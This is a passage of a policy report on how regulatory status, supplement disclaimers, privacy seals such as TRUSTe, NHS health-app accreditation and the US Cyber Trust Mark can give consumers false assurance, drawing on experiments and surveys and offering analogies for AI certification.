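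Voyager Digital, a cryptocurrency broker, kept customers' dollars in an account at an insured bank. It falsely told customers that the insurance would protect them if Voyager itself failed. Voyager filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, and later that month the FDIC and the Federal Reserve demanded that it stop making such claims.

Synapse Financial Technologies, a less visible company, connected financial apps to banks and kept records of whose money was whose. After it filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, its records did not match the banks' balances, and many app users could not withdraw their money. The court-appointed trustee estimated that $65 million to $96 million was missing. Deposit insurance did not cover the loss because no bank had failed.

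An app could truthfully tell users that an insured bank held their deposits, and the users could still misunderstand what would happen if a company between them and the bank collapsed. Such a statement is closer to LCF's statement about its authorisation than Voyager's claim is, because Voyager's claim was false. Neither bankruptcy shows how many customers misunderstood the insurance, or how many would have kept their money elsewhere if they had understood it.

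### Testing the word "regulated"

These cases cannot show how much difference regulatory status made, because nobody can repeat the sales without it. An experiment can vary regulatory status at random, as Belton and colleagues did in their study of imaginary bitcoin investments with 10,817 participants.

Participants read about Vertex, a fictional platform, and decided how to divide £1,000 between its products and cash. Vertex sold two funds that track share prices and a riskier product for betting on share prices with borrowed money. The FCA regulated all three. Vertex also sold bitcoin. The first group read that bitcoin was unregulated, and the second read only that it was regulated. The third group also read that Vertex had to meet FCA standards and keep customers' assets separate from its own, that the compensation scheme did not cover bitcoin, and that customers probably could not complain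 to the ombudsman. The fourth group read all of this, plus details of bitcoin's technology, its risks and the rights of its owners.

Everyone saw a warning that bitcoin was a high-risk investment. The first three groups were also told that they "should not expect to be protected if something goes wrong". These groups included the people who saw only the word "regulated", and some of them still expected protection despite this general warning.

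| What people read about bitcoin | Share who bought any | Average among buyers | Extra investment across the whole group | Protection questions right, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated | 56.7% | £242.02 | – | 2.40 |
| Regulated | 57.2% | £257.19 | £11.92 | 2.54 |
| Regulated, with protections explained | 59.8% | £257.95 | £17.56 | 2.95 |
| Regulated, with protections and product explained | 58.8% | £253.04 | £12.54 | 2.99 |

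After adjusting for age, income, gender, financial literacy and investing experience, the three regulated groups invested between 9 and 13 per cent more than the unregulated group's average of £137.16. The regulated groups did not differ significantly from one another.

The result for the word "regulated" alone is the least certain. The increase was £9.98 without the adjustments, and it was statistically significant only in the model with every adjustment. The word also attracted hardly any new buyers. Most of the increase came from people who were probably willing to buy some bitcoin anyway and put more into it.

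These effects are much smaller than people predict. In an FCA survey that Belton and colleagues cite, 25 per cent of adults without cryptoassets said they would consider buying some if the assets were regulated, and 72 per cent of owners said they would buy more. In the experiment, the share of buyers rose by 3 percentage points at most. Considering a purchase is a weak commitment, and the survey was about real purchases, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about surveys of how people think regulation would affect them.

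### Did false beliefs cause the extra investment?

The word "regulated" left fewer people aware that they could not count on compensation or the ombudsman. But wrongly expecting this protection may not explain why people invested more, because the group with the largest increase, £17.56, had just read that the compensation scheme would not pay.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. In the regulated scenarios, people who believed that either kind of protection applied invested about £27 more in bitcoin. Correct answers fell by 4 percentage points for compensation and 6 for the ombudsman. If these were all different people who had come to hold the mistaken belief, they would make up 10 per cent of the group, and an extra £27 from each would raise the group's average by £2.70, less than a quarter of the £11.92 increase. The £27 is only a correlation, and some people may have moved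 from "don't know" to the mistaken answer, which would not change the share of correct answers. Even so, much of the increase probably had other causes, possibly the two protections that did exist or a general impression of official approval. Belton and colleagues did not design the experiment to tell these apart.

Explaining the protections removed the harm to understanding but improved it little beyond that. Correct answers about compensation rose to 2 or 3 percentage points above the unregulated group's 43.1 per cent, and correct answers about the ombudsman rose to 3 points above its 31.7 per cent. More than half of the people who had read that the compensation scheme did not cover bitcoin still did not say so a few minutes later. The ombudsman question was less clear, because the explanation said only that customers were "unlikely" to be able to complain.

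The groups that read an explanation answered about half of the six questions correctly. They learned what regulation provided, but were hardly better than the unregulated group at recognising what it left out.

The effects on trust were small. The share of people with low trust in cryptoassets fell from 81 to 79 per cent when they read about the protections. Trust in the companies that sell cryptoassets did not change significantly in any group, which counts against the idea that regulation makes people trust everyone connected with a product.

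Trust in the FCA, by contrast, was lower among those who read only that it regulated bitcoin. Among participants who had heard of the regulator, 23 per cent of this group had high trust in it, compared with 26 per cent of the unregulated group. Belton and colleagues suggest that the lack of explanation was to blame, and explaining the protections removed the difference. Bitcoin's poor reputation may instead have affected the FCA's. Sixty-seven per cent of all participants agreed that the FCA should do more to regulate cryptoassets, and being told that bitcoin was regulated made no significant difference.

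### Why the experiment does not measure the halo effect

The money was imaginary, so the results are more useful for comparing the groups than for predicting what people would do with their savings. The protections were also assumptions, which the researchers took from policy discussions that were still going on.

Participants may also have forgotten or ignored what they had read. Only 36 per cent of the unregulated group correctly identified bitcoin's regulatory status afterwards, and the groups that had read that it was regulated did much worse. One possible reason is that participants were asked whether cryptoassets were regulated "in the UK". Someone who knew that they mostly were not, in 2025, might have answered about the real UK instead of the imaginary platform. If many people did this, the experiment may understate the effect of a regulatory status that customers notice and believe.

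The more basic limit is that bitcoin was itself regulated in three of the four scenarios. People in those groups who expected compensation were overestimating the protection this regulation gave them, whereas LCF's customers trusted an unregulated product because the firm that sold it was regulated. Both are false assurance, but the first can happen without any halo effect.

The group that read that bitcoin was unregulated is the closest to LCF's customers, because Vertex was selling them an unregulated product alongside regulated ones. The Consumer Duty is a set of FCA rules that require regulated firms to act in good faith, give clear information, offer suitable products and support, and charge reasonable prices. For each of five such requirements, between 51.6 and 62.5 per cent of this group thought that a cryptoasset provider like Vertex probably or definitely had to meet it. The word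 "regulated" alone added only 1 or 2 percentage points.

This could be a large halo effect, with people assuming that the duties Vertex owed on its share funds extended to bitcoin. People may also believe that any company that looks after money owes such duties. Some participants may have been thinking of Vertex as a whole, in which case they were right that it owed these duties on its regulated products. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every participant saw the same platform.

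To measure the halo effect, researchers would need to keep the unregulated product the same and vary the rest of the seller's business. One group would see bitcoin on a platform that also sold regulated funds, and another would see it on a platform that sold nothing regulated. If more people in the first group expected compensation for bitcoin, the difference would be the halo effect.

The evidence from LCF and bitcoin applies to AI only by analogy, but the same design would work for AI. Suppose a company has a regulator's approval for software that reads X-rays, and also sells a general chatbot that no regulator has checked. Researchers could offer the chatbot to one group under that company's name and to another under the name of a company with no approved products, then ask both groups who they think tested it.

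## How unapproved food supplements come to be seen as government-approved

London Capital & Finance gained credibility from its own authorisation. Fish oil can gain credibility from other companies' products, because American shops sell it close to medicines that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to approve. Many shoppers wrongly think the FDA must have approved the fish oil too, because they assume that somebody screens everything before it goes on sale. The evidence covers only pills and powders, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

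### What the FDA does and does not check

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 (DSHEA) classes vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products as food. Companies can sell them without first proving to the FDA that they are safe or effective. The law presumes that ingredients on the American market before 1994 are safe, according to The Journalist's Resource. For a newer ingredient, the company must notify the FDA 75 days before marketing it and give reasonable grounds for expecting it to be safe. The FDA's final guidance on these notifications, published in October 2026, suggests 25 years as a benchmark for a documented history of safe use (Daniells, 2026, *NDI notifications*).

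Most of the FDA's other work on supplements begins after they are on sale. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Dietary Supplements* (2012), a report by the US health department's watchdog, describes how the FDA follows up complaints and reports of harm, inspects factories and imports, and searches the internet for products that break the rules. The FDA had no complete list of supplements on the market and did not survey the ones in shops. The FDA does regulate supplements, so people who believe this are mistaken only if they assume that regulation includes approval.

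The law treats different kinds of claims on a supplement label differently. A health claim links an ingredient to a lower risk of disease, and the FDA reviews the evidence before allowing it. A "structure/function" claim, such as "calcium builds strong bones", describes an effect on the normal working of the body and needs no approval. A company may write that a product will "support immunity", but not that it will "boost the immune system against colds and flu", because colds and flu are diseases. If the label mentions or implies a disease in this way, the FDA treats the product as an unapproved drug.

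A company that makes a structure/function claim must have evidence for it, notify the FDA within 30 days of putting the product on sale, and print a disclaimer. The FDA reads the notification to check whether the claim is the permitted type. It does not receive the evidence and cannot force the company to hand it over.

The disclaimer reads, "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration ..." The inspector general's staff examined 127 weight-loss and immune-support supplements that made structure/function claims and found that 7 per cent lacked the disclaimer and 20 per cent made disease claims that the law prohibits. The staff chose the products deliberately, not at random, so these figures are not rates for the whole market.

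### How many people assume approval

Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact* describes a survey that asked 3,500 adults whether an agency like the FDA must approve appetite suppressants, herbal products and weight-loss supplements for effectiveness before companies can sell them. Among supplement users, 48.8 per cent agreed that it must, as did 45 per cent of non-users.

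These figures may somewhat overstate how common the mistake is. Some appetite suppressants are prescription drugs, which do need approval, and people tend to agree with survey statements.

*Confidence in the efficacy and safety of dietary supplements among United States active duty army personnel* reports on a survey that asked soldiers whether the government requires that all supplements "will work as promised". Only 3.8 per cent said yes, 46.4 per cent correctly said no, and nearly half answered "don't know". When the question was about safety, 30.3 per cent said yes.

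The safety answer is hard to interpret because the law makes companies responsible for selling safe supplements, so a soldier could say yes without believing that anyone had tested them first. *Dietary Supplement Intake, Adverse Effects, and Reasons for Use by Military Service Members*, a review of research on the armed forces, describes clearer evidence from focus groups, in which some participants were confident that supplements were safe because they believed the FDA approves every label.

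Researchers in the Baltimore area showed 300 adult patients an advertisement for a supplement and asked them about government approval. Fifty-two per cent did not know that the product lacked approval, and 63 per cent did not know that the advertisement had not been approved in advance. Patients with less education were more likely to get both wrong. But the percentages do not show how many patients were sure that the product was approved, which is a stronger error than not knowing that it wasn't.

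Even some doctors, whom patients rely on for advice about what to take, do not know that supplements don't need FDA approval before marketing. *Knowledge Gaps and Educational Interventions in Dietary Supplement Regulations Among Resident Physicians* reports that 25 per cent of 56 resident physicians, who are qualified doctors still in specialist training, did not know this.

The surveys do not give a single figure for false assurance about supplements, because their questions variously covered effectiveness, safety or approval, and only some made it easy for respondents to say they didn't know. The survey of 3,500 adults comes closest to measuring false assurance, because its question was about approval by a government agency before sale.

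### What the disclaimer changes

Congress required the disclaimer partly to correct this kind of mistake. In a 2015 *Health Affairs* article, three researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital reviewed 11 studies of how consumers respond to it. Tufts Health & Nutrition Letter summarises the results. Some people did not notice the disclaimer, and others said it had not changed their view of the product. In randomised tests, people who saw the disclaimer judged a product much as others did without it. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated a product after reading that it had not.

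Some participants noticed the disclaimer but dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection", according to the trade magazine MM&M. Larger type might help people who overlook the disclaimer, but it would do little for those who read it and take it for legal boilerplate.

An average effect close to zero can also hide differences between people. In another pair of experiments, the disclaimer generally had no effect on beliefs about safety or effectiveness, but heavy supplement users responded differently from light users and non-users.

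The disclaimer may even mislead some readers. Holistic Primary Care's *Decoding DSHEA* describes FDA research in which many consumers took the wording to mean that the agency does evaluate supplements. The article gives no figures, so it is weak evidence of how common this misreading is. But the inference is natural, because a note that the FDA has not evaluated one statement suggests that it evaluates others, and it does review health claims.

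Two experiments published in 2011 tested whether learning more about the law changes how people judge supplements. In the first, varying what participants read about FDA approval of an immune-system supplement had no statistically significant effect on how safe or effective they thought it was. In the second, participants who were taught how the 1994 act works rated supplements as less safe and less effective than a control group did.

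The first result seems to conflict with the *Health Affairs* review, which found that people thought a product was safer when they learned that the FDA had approved it. News of approval may affect only people who had not already assumed it. This explanation is incomplete, because people who assume approval should lose confidence when they hear that there was none. The first experiment may also have missed a small effect.

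The second result is better evidence that people trust supplements partly because they assume they are regulated, since the lesson changed only what participants knew about the law. But participants may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, and a lesson in an experiment gets more attention than a label in a shop. Lower ratings are also not necessarily more accurate, because lack of approval means that nobody checked the product in advance, which is not evidence that it is harmful.

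### Why one sentence is not enough

The disclaimer's first sentence is about a statement on the label, not the product. The FDA's explanation, *Why do some supplements have wording (a disclaimer)*, also presents it as a notice that the agency has not evaluated the claim. The second sentence is about the product, but it covers only the product's intended use, not whether anyone tested it. A shopper can therefore believe the whole disclaimer and still think that the FDA tested the capsules.

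The disclaimer also appears among other text that the FDA requires, which can make a label look official even though the agency does not approve supplement labels. The disclaimer itself puts the FDA's name on the package.

The disclaimer also has to overcome what people already believe about shops. Someone confident that a pharmacy could not legally sell an untested pill can conclude either that this belief is wrong or that the disclaimer is a formality. The second conclusion requires much less rethinking, and it fits with the dismissal of the disclaimer as liability protection. The lesson in the 2011 experiment directly addressed the belief about the law, which may be why it worked. In the bitcoin experiment, too, a short note about the limits of compensation corrected few people.

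These explanations fit the results, but the experiments did not test them separately. A further experiment could compare the present wording with a sentence such as "The FDA did not test or approve this product before sale." If the new sentence corrected many more people, the wording would be a large part of the problem. Stronger wording may help. The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study* reports that a study by the Federal Trade Commission, which oversees advertising, concluded that "strong" disclaimers can significantly change how much scientific proof people think a health claim has. But those disclaimers were about the strength of the science, and people may find it easier to accept that a claim is doubtful than that nobody checked the product.

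The disclaimer is also an unreliable guide to which products lack approval, because a supplement that makes no structure/function claim does not need it, yet the FDA has not approved that supplement either. *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists’ Responsibility in Professional Practice* describes a study of weight-loss supplements in which only 53.6 per cent of products displayed the disclaimer. Products with the disclaimer made an average of 7.4 claims, compared with 5.5 for the rest. A careful shopper comparing two packages might therefore conclude that the one without the disclaimer had passed an FDA check. This would be an implied truth effect like the one found with news headlines, although the experiments on supplements did not look for it.

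### Changes to the disclaimer rule

Congress wrote the disclaimer's wording into the 1994 act, but the FDA decides by regulation where it goes on the package. The FDA's rule requires the disclaimer on every panel that carries a structure/function claim, so a bottle with claims on the front and both sides should carry it three times. The FDA announced in its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (11 December 2025) that it would stop enforcing this requirement and would probably propose to remove it. It acknowledged that it had "rarely, if ever, enforced" the requirement. Companies must still print the disclaimer on the label and link each claim to it, for example with an asterisk.

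In May 2026 the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, petitioned the FDA to write the new policy into the regulation (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026). It also wanted the change to apply retroactively and override private lawsuits over labels.

The industry says one disclaimer is enough. A letter to the FDA, quoted in NutraIngredients' *FDA considers rulemaking and enforcement discretion on DSHEA disclaimer* (2025), argues that "consumers are not misled" as long as the disclaimer is prominent and a symbol links it to the claim. The council adds that shoppers are used to following asterisks, but its announcement includes no data on how many do. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, warned that companies could make disclaimers less noticeable, according to HealthDay's *FDA may reduce how often supplement warnings appear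 on labels*.

If the disclaimer hardly changes what people believe, as the experiments suggest, printing it once instead of three times will probably have little effect either way, especially as many companies already print it once. But the experiments also weaken the industry's argument that shoppers are not misled, because many people who read the disclaimer still believe that the FDA evaluated the product.

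Another option is to require approval, which would make the mistaken belief true. In July 2026 the American College of Physicians proposed that supplements should need approval before sale, and trade associations rejected the idea, arguing that supplements are not prescription drugs (Stern, 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*). Requiring approval would protect people who already assume supplements are approved, without relying on them to read the label. It would also put new costs on companies whose products are harmless.

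### What "heart health" suggests to shoppers

Shoppers can overestimate a supplement even if they have no view about the FDA. *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements* (Assadourian, Peterson and Navar, 2025) tested this in two online surveys of American adults in early 2024. Each participant saw one of four labels, assigned at random, and then said how likely the product was to help with various diseases.

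In the first survey, 2,239 people answered questions about a made-up brand of fish oil. Large clinical trials have found that fish oil supplements do not prevent heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Yet 53.9 per cent of people who saw a label with no health claim thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack. When the label said "Supports Heart Health", 62.5 per cent thought so. A label that mentioned cognitive function raised the share who expected a lower risk of dementia from 39.6 to 47.4 per cent.

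A further group saw the claim that fish oil "may reduce risk of coronary heart disease", which the FDA permits after reviewing the evidence. Smaller print on the back described the research as supportive but not conclusive. In this group, 60.3 per cent expected a lower risk of heart attack, compared with 62.5 per cent of those who saw the unreviewed claim. That difference is too small to mean much in groups of this size. People thus drew much the same conclusion whether or not the FDA had reviewed the claim.

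The second survey used Viadin H, a supplement that the researchers invented so that nobody could have heard of it. It had 2,164 participants, and the wording mattered much more:

| Words on the Viadin H label | Expected a lower risk of heart attack | Expected a lower risk of dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Heart Health | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Supports Heart Function | 40.5% | 17.1% |
| Brain Health | 20.2% | 34.5% |
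| Supports Cognitive Function | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Every Viadin H label carried a claim, so the figures compare heart claims with brain claims and do not show what people would have thought of a label without one. When asked about cancer and osteoporosis, which none of the labels mentioned, some participants expected benefits there too, suggesting they were answering carelessly. Careless answers would raise the percentages in all four groups, but they cannot explain why beliefs about heart attacks were twice as common with the heart labels.

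The participants were better educated than Americans in general, and about 80 per cent took supplements. The surveys did not measure purchases or beliefs about who had checked the product. They are therefore evidence that people read too much into a claim, not that people assume the product was approved.

FDA guidance recommends that a company have evidence for each possible interpretation of a structure/function claim. If two in five people take "Heart Health" to mean fewer heart attacks, a company following the guidance would need evidence that its product prevents them. Assadourian and colleagues want such claims to face the same review as health claims. The fish oil results suggest that review would help only if it kept unsupported claims off the label, because people stayed almost as optimistic when a claim was allowed with a qualification on the back.

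### How much comes from regulation

Assumed approval and persuasive packaging can both make people trust a supplement, and the evidence suggests that the importance of each depends on whether people are judging its safety or its effectiveness. In the review of military research, 71 per cent of service members who used supplements were confident that the products worked. Only 3.8 per cent of soldiers in the Army survey thought the government required supplements to work, so most of that confidence probably had other sources. Far more soldiers thought the government required supplements to be safe. Belief in regulation may therefore do more to reassure people about harm than to persuade them of benefits.

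Believing that supplements are government-approved also does not seem to explain why some people take them and others do not. In the survey of 3,500 adults, the shares of users and non-users who held this belief differed by only 3.8 percentage points. Non-users may have no interest in supplements whatever they believe about the law, but the gap would probably be larger if the belief were a major reason for buying them.

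Packaging has a measurable effect, but a single label adds little to what people already think about a familiar product. In the fish oil survey, the share of people who expected protection from heart attacks was about six-sevenths as large when they saw no claim as when they read "Supports Heart Health". Regular users of fish oil showed no significant response to the wording. Their beliefs could have come from advertising, news reports, friends, doctors or earlier packaging, since nearly three-quarters of fish oil products carry at least one health-related structure/function claim.

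People can distrust advertising and still trust the law that governs it. *Decoding DSHEA* mentions a survey by the marketing firm HealthFocus in which 46 per cent of shoppers did not believe many products' health claims, while three-quarters believed that the law requires labels to be accurate. The law does require accurate labels, but it does not require a check before sale. A shopper who doubts a claim on the front of a bottle may still assume that somebody tested the contents.

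The same confusion exists in Poland, where supplement laws differ from the American act. In a Polish survey, *Consumer Trust and Attitudes Towards Advertisements for Dietary Supplements*, 40.3 per cent of respondents classed supplements as over-the-counter medicines and only 4.8 per cent classed them as food. As in the United States, people there buy supplement capsules that look like medicine, and real medicines need approval.

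## How privacy seals and cybersecurity labels are misread, and who applies for them

Firms choose whether to apply for a certification mark, so how useful the mark is to the public depends partly on which firms apply. A mark that is easy to obtain may appeal most to firms that people would otherwise distrust. Because of this adverse selection, certified firms can be less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The evidence comes from website privacy seals, health apps and internet-connected devices, so it applies to AI certification marks only by analogy.

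### Why an easy mark attracts the wrong firms

If inspections were random and error-free, as assumed earlier, a marked product would always be a safer choice than an unmarked one. With most certifiers, however, firms decide whether to apply and then pay the certifier. Edelman argues in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that tough rules are especially unlikely when a certifier earns a fee for each certificate and nothing for a rejection.

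Suppose that 900 of 1,000 firms are honest and 100 are not. One in ten honest firms applies for a mark, since most already have their customers' trust, but four in ten dishonest firms do. The certifier passes all 90 honest applicants and catches half of the 40 dishonest ones. Of the 110 firms it certifies, 20 (18 per cent) are dishonest, compared with 80 (9 per cent) of the 890 firms without a mark. Customers who look for the mark therefore end up with riskier firms, even though the certifier did some checking. For certified firms to be safer than the rest, it would have to catch more than three-quarters of the dishonest applicants.

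Edelman (2009) uses Bayes' rule in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* to show that a mark should increase people's trust in a firm only if trustworthy firms are more likely than untrustworthy ones to hold it.

### The TRUSTe seal

Edelman tested this condition on TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of online trust seals, which charged websites up to $7,999 a year. As an independent measure of which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. It entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the sites' programs, installed them on isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware, and it looked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to other bad sites. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board and disclosed this.

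The comparison covered about half a million of the most popular websites. It included a second seal, from the Better Business Bureau's BBBOnLine. The Bureau is a network of local organisations that handle complaints about firms.

| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
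| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were thus more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Almost 95 per cent of sealed sites still passed SiteAdvisor's tests, so the seal was only weak evidence that a site was untrustworthy. Visitors who trusted a sealed site were usually right, but the seal gave them no reason to trust it more.

TRUSTe's members still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, although the statistical evidence was weaker. He was testing whether sealed sites did worse simply because they were more complicated. A site with forms and downloads has more ways to fail than a page of text, and its owner has more reason to want a privacy seal. Members also did worse after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

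None of this shows why firms applied. Some may have wanted to disguise bad behaviour, while others may have wanted to reassure people because they collected a lot of email addresses. The motive matters for judging the firms, but a visitor who relied on the seal faced the same risk either way.

BBBOnLine did better, but this result rests on very few cases. SiteAdvisor found that 3 of the 287 sites with the BBBOnLine seal were untrustworthy, while about 7 would have been untrustworthy at the rate for sites without the seal. The difference was not statistically significant in Edelman's regressions, so the safest conclusion is that BBBOnLine showed no clear sign of adverse selection.

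BBBOnLine's stricter checks are a plausible reason. An applicant had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen privacy rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. But BBBOnLine's checking was slow. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau also ran a "reliability" seal, which had about 50,000 members and scrutinised each one less. Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy.

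Edelman suggests that some users are slow to learn that the TRUSTe seal is a bad sign, which could explain why firms kept paying for it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies that wanted to avoid government regulation of online privacy, and later applicants could benefit from the good name those companies had given the seal. The membership lists fit this account. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 1.8 per cent of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006. (These figures cover all members, not only the most popular sites.) But Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years and had to assume that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

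### What the seal was supposed to cover

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This does not rule out adverse selection. The certifier in the example above rejects 15 per cent of its applicants, yet the firms it certifies are still riskier as a group than the uncertified firms.

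TRUSTe also said that one company Edelman had named, FunWebProducts, had never held the seal and appeared on the membership list because of a database error. Edelman replied that the list had also included six nearly identical sites from the same owner. If all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites and none had held the seal, the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members would fall from 5.4 to 4.7 per cent, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

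TRUSTe's more important objection, about scope, was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It said consumers could be confident that a certified site complied with "the disclosed privacy policy" and offered them informed choices. This is much narrower than a promise that a site is safe to deal with. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe did not restrict what software a site offered for download or how much email it sent. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts to people who completed a series of offers from its partners. A test address given to the site received 485 emails a week. Because the site's privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, it could cause this much email to be sent and still comply with the policy.

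Another member, Webhancer, made software that tracked which websites people visited. According to Edelman, the software often ended up on people's computers without their consent. TRUSTe confirmed that Webhancer held the seal and said Webhancer would have to submit its software to a separate certification programme that was about to start. The existing seal was for the website, and Edelman pointed out that a consumer who saw it could wrongly conclude that TRUSTe had already reviewed the software.

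TRUSTe and Edelman could therefore both be right. TRUSTe was checking whether a website followed its stated privacy policy, while Edelman was asking whether people would regret dealing with the company behind it. A visitor deciding whether to install a program is more likely to care about Edelman's question, and a seal with "trust" in its name can lead the visitor to think somebody has answered it.

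The seal's real scope was also hard to find out. A reader who commented on TRUSTe's reply had found nothing on its website saying that the seal didn't cover abuse through software, and asked where the site explained the scope. The reader quoted TRUSTe's chief executive making the same distinction seven years earlier about RealNetworks, a member whose software had collected information about its users.

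The seal also failed on a practice it did cover. Gratis Internet, another TRUSTe member, sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million users although its privacy policy said it would not. Edelman writes that TRUSTe had investigated complaints about the company in 2004 and cleared it. TRUSTe replied that it had ended the company's certification before the New York Attorney General sued. Even a person who knew exactly what the seal meant could have trusted it too much, because TRUSTe had not detected the breach in time.

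The study did not measure what visitors thought the seal meant. Edelman assumed that they took it as a general sign of good business practice, and his support for this was indirect. Hundreds of firms renewed their seals every year, even though any of them could have tested whether the seal increased registrations by showing it to only some visitors. Edelman also cites research finding that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers. This evidence suggests that some people responded to seals, but it does not show that they misunderstood them, which is also needed to establish false assurance.

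### Health apps approved by the NHS

A mark can also mislead people who understand its scope, if the certifier takes applicants at their word. The National Health Service (NHS) in England opened its Health Apps Library, a list of apps that doctors could recommend to patients, in March 2013. Its appraisal was meant to ensure that apps were clinically safe and complied with data protection law. For privacy, the NHS asked developers to declare what data their apps transmitted and to show that they had registered with the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces that law.

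In *Unaddressed privacy risks in accredited health and wellness apps*, Huckvale, Prieto and colleagues (2015) tested 79 of the 88 apps in the library. For six months they used the apps with made-up personal details, intercepted everything the apps sent over the internet, and examined the files left on the phones.

| Problem | Number of apps |
|---|---|
| Sent identifying information without encryption | 23 of the 35 that sent any |
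| Sent identifying and health information together without encryption | 4 of 79 |
| Stored personal or sensitive information on the phone without encryption | All 42 that stored any |
| Had no privacy policy | 26 of 79 |
| Sent information that the privacy policy did not mention | 38 of the 49 that sent information and had a policy |

Encryption scrambles information so that someone who intercepts it cannot read it. Some apps sent identifying details unencrypted, including email addresses, full names and account logins. Two apps also had flaws in their online services that would have let an intruder read other users' information.

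A certifier's findings depend heavily on the standard it chooses. No app sent information that its privacy policy explicitly said it would not send. A certifier checking only for broken promises would therefore have found none, even though most policies omitted some of what the apps sent.

A patient who believed that the NHS had considered privacy was right, unlike a visitor who thought that the TRUSTe seal covered software. But the patient would have been wrong to suppose that anyone had examined what an app transmitted, because the NHS app library relied largely on developers' declarations. Huckvale and colleagues argue that users could reasonably have assumed that apps in the library followed data protection principles.

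The researchers did not test similar apps from outside the library, so the study is not evidence of adverse selection. Accredited apps could have had these faults and still been better than the rest. The researchers also did not ask patients what they thought accreditation involved. They installed no updates during the tests, so their results describe the versions available in July 2013. They told the library about the security flaws in November 2014.

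### What the US Cyber Trust Mark will certify

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as baby monitors and home security cameras. The Federal Communications Commission set out the rules in *Cybersecurity Labeling for Internet of Things* (2024). To qualify, a product must protect the data it stores and sends, restrict access, receive software updates securely and help detect attacks. Its maker must also keep security records, accept reports of problems and keep customers informed.

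A recognised laboratory tests the product, and the maker then applies to one of several private organisations called label administrators. The label shows only that the product has passed, without a grade. Anyone can scan its QR code to see when the product was certified, which laboratory tested it and how long the maker promises to keep fixing serious vulnerabilities.

A shopper could easily think the mark covers more than it does. It is about security, not privacy, and a camera could protect recordings from hackers while its maker shared them with advertisers. The FCC left open whether the product's online record should list its sensors and any data sharing. The criteria also don't cover what a talking toy's chatbot tells a child. The FCC acknowledges that the label "does not guarantee complete device security" and wants a public education campaign to explain this.

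The FCC considered and rejected a proposal to certify products once and print the test date. Under that proposal, a product could have been sold as new long after its security had become outdated. The FCC's order required makers to renew their certification but did not say how often. The FCC has proposed renewal every three years and is considering more frequent checks after sale for baby monitors, home security cameras and products for children, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Public comments are due by 23 December 2026.

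No product carries the Cyber Trust Mark yet. The FCC paused the programme in June 2025 because the lead administrator, UL Solutions, was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*. UL withdrew that December, and the FCC named the ioXt Alliance, a non-profit, as its replacement in April 2026 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026). In August the agency said the administrators it had conditionally approved could not yet authorise anyone to use the label. *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the security requirements and test methods are still unsettled and that the commissioner in charge wants labels on products in 2027.

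Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme has been running since October 2020 and has four levels. As originally designed, the lower two rely on declarations by the maker, while laboratories test products for the upper two. A label lasts for as long as the maker provides security updates, up to three years. The levels give shoppers more information than a single pass mark would, but shoppers need to know that a device at the lowest level may carry a government label without laboratory testing.

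### Will insecure products attract the mark?

The American scheme has several protections that TRUSTe lacked. Laboratories will test products before they receive the mark, and label administrators will test samples of certified products on sale. A maker whose product fails will have 20 days to correct it or lose the mark. These checks should deter makers of insecure devices from applying, if the final standards are strict enough for such devices to fail.

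Makers will pay fees, and several label administrators will handle applications, so an administrator could gain business by being easy to satisfy. To counter this, the FCC requires all administrators to apply the same standards and obtain independent accreditation.

The legal effects could also influence who applies. The FCC refused to protect certified makers from lawsuits, so a company with poor security takes a risk by displaying the mark. But the agency described certification as an "indicium of reasonableness" if hackers break into a certified product, a sign that the maker took reasonable care. Some makers may want the mark for that reason.

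### What the device-label experiments measured

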